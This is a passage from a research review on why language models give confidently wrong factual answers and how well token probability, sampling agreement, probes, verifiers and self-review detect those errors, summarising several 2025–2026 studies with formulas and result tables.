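This pattern follows partly from the labelling method. An error is labelled associated if it changes when the model can't attend to the name, so associated errors must depend on that attention. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and respond with two interventions that the labelling did not use. They corrupted the internal states at the name and, separately, those at the last token. Both interventions disturbed associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less.

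That reply is only partly convincing, because corrupting the states at the name removes much of the same information as blocking attention to them. The labelling method may also favour confident errors. If a model's probabilities are already spread over many names, blocking attention changes them little, so a large divergence is easier to reach from a confident answer. Token probability may fail to detect associated errors partly because the method sorted the confident errors into that group.

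This objection applies less to two of the results. Page views come from outside the model, and the probe on the last token could use any feature of the state but reached only 0.69. The study is therefore good evidence that some confident errors closely resemble correct recall. It is weaker evidence that the association raised the confidence, and it covers only four kinds of fact in two small models.

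### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that some errors would arise even if that text contained no mistakes. The proof compares producing statements with judging them. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half plausible errors, and use the language model as a judge that calls a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Then

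err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the chance that the model generates an error, err_judge is the share of the mixture that it misjudges, V is the set of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining drives it towards zero, because if there were a gap, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions. So a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors must generate errors.

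Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. A pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

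This explains why a model makes errors, but not why it is confident in them. A calibrated model that has never seen a person's birthday should spread its probability over the whole year, so repeated sampling would give different dates and show that the model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. In the terms used earlier, his birthday is a known unknown for the model.

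Kalai and colleagues describe two other sources of error that are more likely to mislead. One is a model that represents the problem badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although there is only one. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters, so it cannot check its answer just by looking again. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The other source is false text in the training data. If the data repeats a misconception often enough, a model that imitates the data well will give that misconception a high probability.

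Kalai and colleagues argue that training after pretraining could teach models to admit ignorance, but that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, while the tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who selects models by right-or-wrong scores will prefer one that always guesses to an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure.

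They propose that each question state a confidence target t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. With a target of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with 0.9 it is 9 points. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 points under ordinary grading, but would lose 0.4 on average with the target of 0.5. The net score of the AA-Omniscience benchmark has the same penalty as a target of 0.5. Stating the target in the question matters, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are simply answering to different standards.

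The incentive to guess explains why a model answers at all. A model that guesses could still spread its probability over many answers, but a reward for correct answers should concentrate it on one. Suppose that a model has three candidate answers with chances of 40%, 30% and 30% of being right. If it samples them in those proportions, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time. If it always gives the first, it will be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards only correctness therefore pushes the model towards the first answer every time. Its token probability and the agreement among its samples would both approach 100% for an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. Both measures could then fail to show the model's uncertainty, even though it has learned nothing false.

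The evidence is consistent with this but limited. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors of a pretrained Mistral model and its instruction-tuned version, which was further trained to follow requests, on questions that each model could otherwise answer. About 20% of the pretrained model's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

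Higher confidence in errors is less of a problem if confidence in right answers also rises, because one can then raise the threshold. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used thresholds chosen to separate right answers from errors. With token probability as the signal, the share of Mistral's errors above the threshold rose from 17.6% to 22.4% after instruction tuning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but fell from 39.6% to 28.7% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. With semantic entropy, the share rose from 11.2% to 22.8% on TriviaQA and from 20.0% to 31.2% on Natural Questions. Instruction tuning inflated the raw probabilities, but whether it made errors harder to separate from right answers depended on the questions and the signal.

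Concentrating probability on one answer can also be useful. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can improve factual recall without adding new facts, by rewarding the model when it produces the right answer. An answer that was improbable then becomes the usual one. This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer to begin with.

Another option is to reward the stated confidence itself. Suppose that a model states a confidence q and loses (q − 1)² points if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. This is the Brier rule, long used to score weather forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is

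p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = p. For an answer with a 40% chance, stating 40% costs 0.24 points on average and stating 100% costs 0.60, so bluffing no longer pays.

Even a perfect rule of this kind can only teach a model to use differences it can detect. For the most popular group of people, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct and 14% were associated errors. If the model could not tell these apart at all, its best option would be to state a confidence of about 79% (52/66) for all of them. It would then be perfectly calibrated on these answers, with an AUROC of 0.5. Better incentives should therefore help most with guesses about obscure facts and least with false associations. Refusal training's weak results on associated errors fit this prediction.

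### Known facts that a prompt overrides

A missing fact cannot explain the hydrochloric acid error, because the model answered correctly without the child's preamble. To find more errors of this kind, Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times, once using the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness, and required every answer to match the correct one exactly. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the models were versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

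They then repeated the known questions after one of two preambles. One was the child's request. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only need to pass. It says that Alice is smarter and that guessing is better than leaving a blank, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Bob gives the answers. A model that answers wrongly after this preamble may be playing Bob, and a high token probability would then mean only that the text suits the character. The child preamble mostly avoids this problem because the child only asks the questions.

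The three certainty measures were the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each, Simhi and colleagues set the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes if one treats every confident answer as right and every doubtful one as wrong:

T* = argmin over t of [ number of errors with certainty above t + number of correct answers with certainty below t ].

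They computed the threshold from equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Errors are much rarer in the full data, so using the natural proportions would have lowered the threshold and counted more errors as confident. They also removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been a synonym or variant spelling of the right one. Even with these precautions, between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

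If such errors were only noise, those above the threshold with the child preamble would reappear with the Alice and Bob preamble no more often than chance. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. They compared it with the overlap in 10,000 random draws of the same number of errors. For Llama on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by token probability, the confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for the random draws. The overlap was higher than chance for every model, both sets of questions and all three confidence measures. The smallest difference was 7% against 3%, for Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy.

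The confident errors tend to fall on the same questions, as one would expect of a blind spot. But an overlap of 27% between two sets of equal size means they share only about 43% of their members, so more than half of the confident errors with one preamble did not recur as confident errors with the other. The test also does not identify a cause. Some questions may have answers that a model always states with high probability, right or wrong, and confident errors on those questions would recur too.

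The HACK study uses the same method to sort errors by whether the model has the fact and whether it is confident.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

It keeps the Alice and Bob preamble but also tests everyday ones, some that ask for accuracy and others that resemble messages people send to chatbots. The everyday preambles also changed answers. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models answered 4% to 14% of known questions incorrectly, depending on the model and preamble. With the everyday preambles, 9% to 43% of the errors were confident. For Mistral with everyday preambles, combining the two rates gives confident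 errors on roughly 1% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 4% of those in Natural Questions.

The content of the preamble made little difference. Gemma got 4.0% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong when told to be truthful and 4.2% wrong in the Alice and Bob setting, so something other than the pressure to do badly must cause most of these errors. The format may be responsible, since the knowledge test showed the model three example questions with answers, while the preambles came with only one. The phrase "overridden by the prompt" may therefore be too strong. The model may be able to recall these facts only under favourable conditions, so that almost any change to the prompt can make it fail.

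To check that the models had these facts, Simhi and colleagues changed each model's internal states as it answered. They averaged the states behind correct answers and those behind errors, then added the difference to certain parts of the model. This technique, known as steering, supplies no outside facts. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though most of the errors on known questions remained. But if a new preamble can make an answer wrong, almost any disturbance may be able to make it right again, so the knowledge test remains the stronger evidence that the models had the facts.

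### Answers that a model holds but does not give

If recall depends on the prompt, a single wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, distinguishing facts a model had encoded from facts it knew. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it, without reasoning first, when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. Two questions followed the order of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

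GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they failed on 11% to 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. Because the questions need no chain of inference, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded.

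The definitions make the gap between encoding and knowledge look larger, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Still, the definitions don't easily explain some of the detailed results. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked in the original order and 74% in reverse. But when the reverse questions offered a choice of answers, most models did better on them than on the direct questions, so they could recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

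Failed recall is most common for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly as many facts from the least visited fifth of the articles as from the most visited fifth (94.5% and 99.5%), but it recalled 63% of the encoded facts in the first group and 85% in the second. False associations, by contrast, are most common for well-known subjects. The two causes are therefore probably distinct, although some errors could involve both.

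None of these figures shows how confident the models were. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) come closer in *On the Tip of the Tongue* by looking at the moment a model begins its answer. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

A first token is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right start with a wrong one of the same type to which the model gave about the same probability, such as the "L" of London. They used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's leading candidates. In the four models tested, the right start led to a more confident continuation in 60% to 67% of cases, compared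 with 50% expected by chance. So the models had some information pointing to the right answer, but not much.

When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and keep the most confident result, accuracy improved only slightly, even though for two-thirds of the questions at least one of the results was correct. The start that led to the correct answer usually produced more confidence than the other alternatives, but less than the wrong start the model had originally chosen. The same biases that produced the error also affect the model's confidence in each candidate.

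Most of these failures come with some warning. The models' uncertainty was highest at the first token, and in every model this uncertainty helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85. Uncertainty dropped sharply after that token because the start of a name largely determines the rest. A confidence score averaged over a long answer can therefore hide the high uncertainty at the first token. In the confident errors described by Simhi and colleagues, uncertainty was low even at the first token.

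Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside models that gave a wrong one. They used eight models with up to 8 billion parameters and 500 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. They tested whether the first token of the right answer stood out from the answers to similar questions at the middle layers. A trained probe detected it in 27% to 31% of failures, but a control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, so part of the figure is due to the method. Two other ways of reading the layers gave rates between 23% and 43%. The three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures.

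Whether the model then gives that answer depends on its final scores. Let z_a be the score of the right token and z_b that of its strongest rival. The model chooses the right token only if the margin

M = z_a − z_b

is above zero. Ruscio and Thompson raised the internal support for the right token to the level that is typical when the model succeeds. The right token then won in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. This shows that more support would be enough, but not that a lack of support was the original cause. One has to know the right answer to make the edit, and the same push would probably also promote many wrong tokens. It worked no better on failures where the answer had been readable. The complete answer was right in only 30% to 38% of cases, so a correct first token often led to another wrong name.

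A better clue comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. Ruscio and Thompson copied internal states from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the model. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while states from a different question did so in at most 12%. The failed run therefore lacked information specific to the fact, and the prompt format had determined whether that information reached the later layers. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model, but the result fits the idea that a model can access some facts only under favourable conditions.

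### Which causes amount to a knowledge gap?

A language model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability across alternatives, so the gap is usually detectable. In the study by Cheang and colleagues, the unassociated errors are the clearest cases of missing information, and token probability separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86. This differs from Kruger and Dunning's claim about people, that the same gap in knowledge both causes a mistake and hides it.

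The claim fits better when something false fills a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that has never learned that Obama was born in Honolulu has no fact to weigh against his link to Chicago, so the gap both allows the error and removes the reason to doubt it. This is the closest parallel to the white dog. The same happens when training text repeats a misconception, or when a model counts letters it cannot see. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether their models could give the right answers under other prompts, so it is unclear how many of LLaMA's 1,406 associated errors involve a gap. In their study of similar scientists, Hu and colleagues found that associations can also override facts that a model states correctly when asked directly.

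Rewards for guessing fit only half of the claim. A gap in the model's knowledge produces the error, but training hides it by teaching the model to answer anyway, and perhaps by concentrating its probability on one guess. Because the gap and the training are separate causes, it should be possible to correct the effect of training without filling the gap. The model could then admit that it doesn't know the facts it still lacks.

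In failed recall, the model has the fact but does not retrieve it, so missing knowledge cannot explain the error. Failed recall can still create a shared blind spot if the same feature of a prompt leads the model to a wrong answer and keeps its confidence high. But teaching the model more facts would not fix these errors, and testing its knowledge would not predict them.

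## Which of a model's own warning signs still work when it is confidently wrong?

Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is a popular warning sign because checking for it requires no training data or access to the model's internals. But it can't reveal errors that the model repeats in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors and tested four kinds of confidence signal on them. Agreement among samples was useless, token probability did little better, and probes kept much of their accuracy.

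### Self-consistent errors

The definition starts from the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The model then answers the same question k more times with some randomness. Its first answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r_k ≡ r₀,

where r₀ is the first answer, r₁ to r_k are the samples, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". All other errors are inconsistent, so a single deviating sample is enough to put an error in that group.

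Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5. They counted two answers as having the same meaning if a model classified each as implying the other. Llama-3.1-70B marked the answers right or wrong, and a manual check of 300 marks found one mistake.

How often repeated samples agree depends strongly on the temperature. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. If one token decides the answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, with 0.2 for a single rival, its probability at that temperature rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. All 15 samples will then agree on it 40% of the time, compared with only 3.5% at a temperature of 1 (0.8¹⁵). Some self-consistent errors are therefore answers the model is moderately uncertain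 about, and sampling at a higher temperature would expose them. This would help less with the hydrochloric acid error, because with a probability of 0.98, all 15 samples would still match about three times in four.

Larger models make fewer errors mostly because they make fewer inconsistent ones. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. As models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

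Larger models also give more right answers, so their consistent answers may well be more likely to be right than a smaller model's. But agreement misses a growing share of the errors that remain. If a small model makes 100 self-consistent and 300 inconsistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, the share that repeated sampling cannot reveal rises from 25% to 50%. The number of self-consistent errors could also stay level because some old errors disappear while others become consistent. Ding's results for gpt-4.1, which repeated its answers more than the smaller mini without being more accurate, fit that explanation.

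### How the signals compare

A trained probe usually improves with more examples, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of both kinds of error. Tan and colleagues built two datasets for each model and question set, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with the same number of inconsistent errors. Both datasets had the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ and the range across four models and both question sets.

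| Signal | Llama, self-consistent | Llama, inconsistent | All models, self-consistent | All models, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

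Semantic entropy, the best of the three signals that need no training on inconsistent errors, is the worst on self-consistent ones. One can work out this result without an experiment. If every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is zero, so each self-consistent error gets the highest possible confidence. A correct answer can at best tie with it. Let c be the share of correct answers whose samples also all agree. Each tie counts half and every other pair counts zero, so

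AUROC = c/2,

which cannot exceed 0.5. A score of 0.46 corresponds to a c of 92%. It measures how often the model varies its correct answers and carries no information about the errors. The highest measured value, 0.54, is slightly above the limit, probably because the detector drew ten new samples, and an error that was the same 15 times can still vary in the next ten.

Selecting errors by consistency also affects the other rows, because answers with high token probability are more likely to repeat. The self-consistent errors therefore tend to have high token probability. The inconsistent group has the opposite bias, which makes every signal related to agreement look better there. The gap between the two columns therefore overstates how much harder self-consistent errors inherently are to detect. A better test would require the correct answers to be consistent too, since someone who sees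 15 identical answers wants to know whether that answer is right. Semantic entropy would score about 0.5 on that test, and token probability would probably do a little better than in the table.

However, the selection does reflect a real situation, which a single average over all errors would hide. Because AUROC is an average over pairs, the score for a mixture of self-consistent and other errors is the weighted average of the scores for each group. If a quarter of Llama's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.88, or about 0.78. It would look like a useful detector even though it gave no warning of a quarter of the errors.

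In this test, Tan and colleagues averaged token probability over all tokens of the answer, which may have hidden some of the uncertainty that Sok and colleagues found at the first token. P(True) did better on TriviaQA (0.68 to 0.75) than on SciQ (0.53 to 0.66). Asking a model to judge an answer can therefore reveal something that repeating the question does not.

### Why probes keep part of their power

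A probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it doesn't depend on confidence matching correctness. It can pick up any feature of the model's internal states that correlates with errors, including features that have no effect on the output. If a model is often wrong about one kind of question, a probe can learn to flag that kind even if the model always answers such questions confidently.

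The same advantage limits how well the results apply to new questions. Averaged over the eight tests, probes scored 0.81 on self-consistent errors when trained on the same set of questions and 0.75 when trained on the other set. They were also trained only on self-consistent errors. An unfiltered sample of a model's errors would include many inconsistent ones, and a probe trained on it might learn mainly to detect those. The refusal training by Cheang and colleagues failed similarly, because a model that learned to refuse its guesses rarely refused its false associations.

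An AUROC of 0.8 is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch a given error. Suppose a model gives 1,000 consistent answers, 50 of them wrong. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half of the errors also flags about 12% of the correct answers. A reviewer who read the 136 flagged answers would find 25 errors, over three times the rate in random checks, but would miss the other 25.

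Simple probes usually read the internal state at one token. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a larger probe called Gnosis that reads the final layer's states across the whole answer. It also reads the attention maps, which record how much each token drew on the others. Gnosis compresses both inputs to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It has about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged.

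On Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. A simple probe scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Across four models, Gnosis scored 0.83 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for average token probability. Gnosis usually beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ghasemabadi and Niu used as an outside judge. But Gemini did better on the answers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in mathematics (0.92 against 0.85) and on MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.75).

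So a model's internal states contain more information about its errors than a simple probe extracts. But these scores are averages over all errors, so they do not measure how well Gnosis detects self-consistent ones. Every probe Tan and colleagues tested did worse on those. Gnosis's lead over simple probes may also shrink on these errors if it comes mostly from signs of difficulty in long answers, since a fluent false association would lack those signs.

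### Adding a second model's internal states

Tan and colleagues reasoned that the model's own states might lack the evidence needed, and turned to a verifier, a second model that reads the question and the proposed answer. The verifier does not write anything. A second probe reads its internal states, and the final error score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V,

where s_M is the score from the model that answered, s_V is the score from the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on separate validation data.

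This cross-model probe improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 for probes trained on the same set of questions and by 0.05 to 0.10 for those trained on the other set. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs only one pass through the verifier, whereas comparing samples from two models requires generating 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

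Results depended on the choice of verifier. The next table covers self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Best weight λ | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

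The model's own states added almost nothing to the two large verifiers, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight on them was zero. Most of the gain with these verifiers comes from having a more capable model read the answer. The small verifiers were slightly worse than the model's own probe but improved the combined score. That improvement may come from new evidence or simply from averaging two imperfect classifiers.

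The idea rests on how rarely the two models shared errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found that gpt-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answer 71% of the time when both were wrong, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ding's models chose among four options, while the models here wrote their own answers. Llama, which is five times larger than Qwen, also had to be wrong in every sample, and this strict definition partly explains the low overlap.

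### Does it help to ask the same model to check?

People often ask a model to review what it has just written. This is a poor test if the model treats its own text as correct, and Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how strongly it does so. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The size of the blind spot is

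1 − P(correct | error in own reply) / P(correct | error in user's message),

where P is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. A value of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never corrects itself on errors it can correct for a user.

The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The table gives their average accuracy on three sets of questions, from additions such as 1 + 1 to competition mathematics.

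| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| In the model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In its own reply, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. The word contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to correct the error. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In several common training sets for ordinary models, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical examples contain 30 and 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

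Tsui's blind spot differs from a high-confidence error because Tsui wrote the errors into the model's replies. A model would presumably give the 3 in "1 + 1 = 3" a very low probability, so token probability might have flagged many of these errors. The experiment shows that a model can continue from a mistake without pointing it out, even if its confidence signals would have given a warning.

The result for errors that models made themselves is more relevant and much weaker. When Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, as if someone else had made them, the models corrected 4% to 11%. Tsui treats this as the minimum share that the models had the knowledge to correct, although a few of these answers might also have changed on a simple retry.

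*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested having a model review its own work in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

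| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New conversation, text only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, first review | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a new conversation was better than a second review in the old one, but its small lead over a first review in the old conversation could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The paper's first version reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew two of those claims after finding that they came from one of three runs and that the records of another run might have been edited. The remaining comparison is also flawed, because the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the old conversation and in English in the new one. All four conditions missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

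The paper's own draft also provides an example with natural errors. Song wrote it with Claude's help and used new conversations to review it. The first review reported 15 errors but missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references, which a later review found. Both reviews missed two figures attributed to Tsui, which Song later discovered do not appear in Tsui's paper. Starting a new conversation removes the old context but does not supply the facts needed to recognise an invented figure.

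Asking a model to reconsider its answer can also introduce errors. Song cites earlier studies in which models responded by changing correct answers to wrong ones. If a model changes its answer whenever someone questions it, the change is no evidence that the first answer was wrong.

### Confidence after a task

People usually have a better idea of how they did on a test after taking it. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) checked whether the same is true of chatbots. In three of their studies, people and models predicted how many answers they would get right, did the task without feedback, and then estimated how many they got right. The tasks were to recognise 20 sketches, answer 22 trivia questions, and answer 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, for which the data were not online. The table gives the average distance between the estimate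 and the true score, before and after the task.

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 3.7 | 4.8 → 4.3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.5 → 3.7 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 6.4 → 6.6 |
| Gemini | 9.1 → 13.5 | 4.9 → 6.7 | 1.6 → 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | not included | 2.2 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku | not included | 2.5 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

The most striking result is Gemini's on the sketches, where it predicted 10.0 correct answers, got 0.9, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.4. But Haiku's estimates improved in both of its studies and Sonnet's improved in one, while people's did not improve on trivia. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's news report for Carnegie Mellon University, therefore oversimplifies when it says that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

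Haiku's improved estimate of its score would not help anyone find its errors. On the trivia questions, it lowered the estimate from 14.8 to 13.7, close to its true score of 13.2, but its confidence in individual answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.48). The other models' AUROCs on those questions were only 0.57 to 0.65. The versions tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these numbers may not apply to current models.

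### Confidence under opposition

An opponent who points out weaknesses might correct a model's confidence even if performing a task does not reliably do so. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning.

Since exactly one side wins each debate, the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%, however good the debaters are. The average started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by putting their chance at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the starting average to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1%.

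Each model stated its confidence before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always read one more speech for its own side than against it. That might explain some of the confidence above 50%, but not the rise, because the balance became more even over time, from one speech for and none against to three for and two against. Confidence more likely rose because each round added more of the model's own argument to the context. Telling models to also consider why the opponent could win reduced the rise to 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

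Policy debates have no answer key, and the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed. Their study therefore shows that debaters were overconfident on average, but not which ones were wrong. It also suggests that stated confidence is a worse warning sign late in an argument than at the start, which fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models assign more confidence to an answer when it is presented as their own.

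### What an error that disappears in a fresh context implies

If a model makes an error in one conversation and corrects it in another that contains no new facts, it already had the knowledge it needed. The blind spot came from something in the first conversation that led to the error and kept the model's confidence high. In the hydrochloric acid example, drawing 15 or even 1,000 more samples with the child's preamble would not help much, because they would all share the cause of the error. Asking the question once without the preamble would probably reveal the error.

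This inference needs two checks. The model must answer correctly in the fresh context more often than luck would explain, which is why Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six. It must also object to wrong answers more often than to correct ones. Half of Tsui's trivial questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, so a model that contradicted every user would get that half right. The mathematics questions are better evidence, because a model can't find the right number just by rejecting a wrong one.

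Changing the context reveals more errors on some questions than on others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the form of the prompt, for example by shuffling the options, and measured how often a model's choice changed between two randomly chosen forms. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the open model GPT-NeoX-20B was right about 29% of the time whatever the form, but its choice changed on 52% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which contains many popular misconceptions, it was right 20% of the time and its choice changed on only 23% of the questions. Most of its errors on TruthfulQA therefore stayed the same when the form changed. Ganesh and colleagues also found that common error detectors respond to consistency rather than correctness, so they give little warning of such errors.

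One of their medical questions describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. Its instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, even though tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and the safer amoxicillin was among the options. An error that persists when the options are reordered does not prove that the model lacks the fact, since it might still produce it if asked a different question or given time to reason. But neither repeating the question nor reordering its options gives any warning here, so a warning would have to come from a probe trained on similar errors or a source outside the model.

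## Does a model know its own correctness better than an outsider does?

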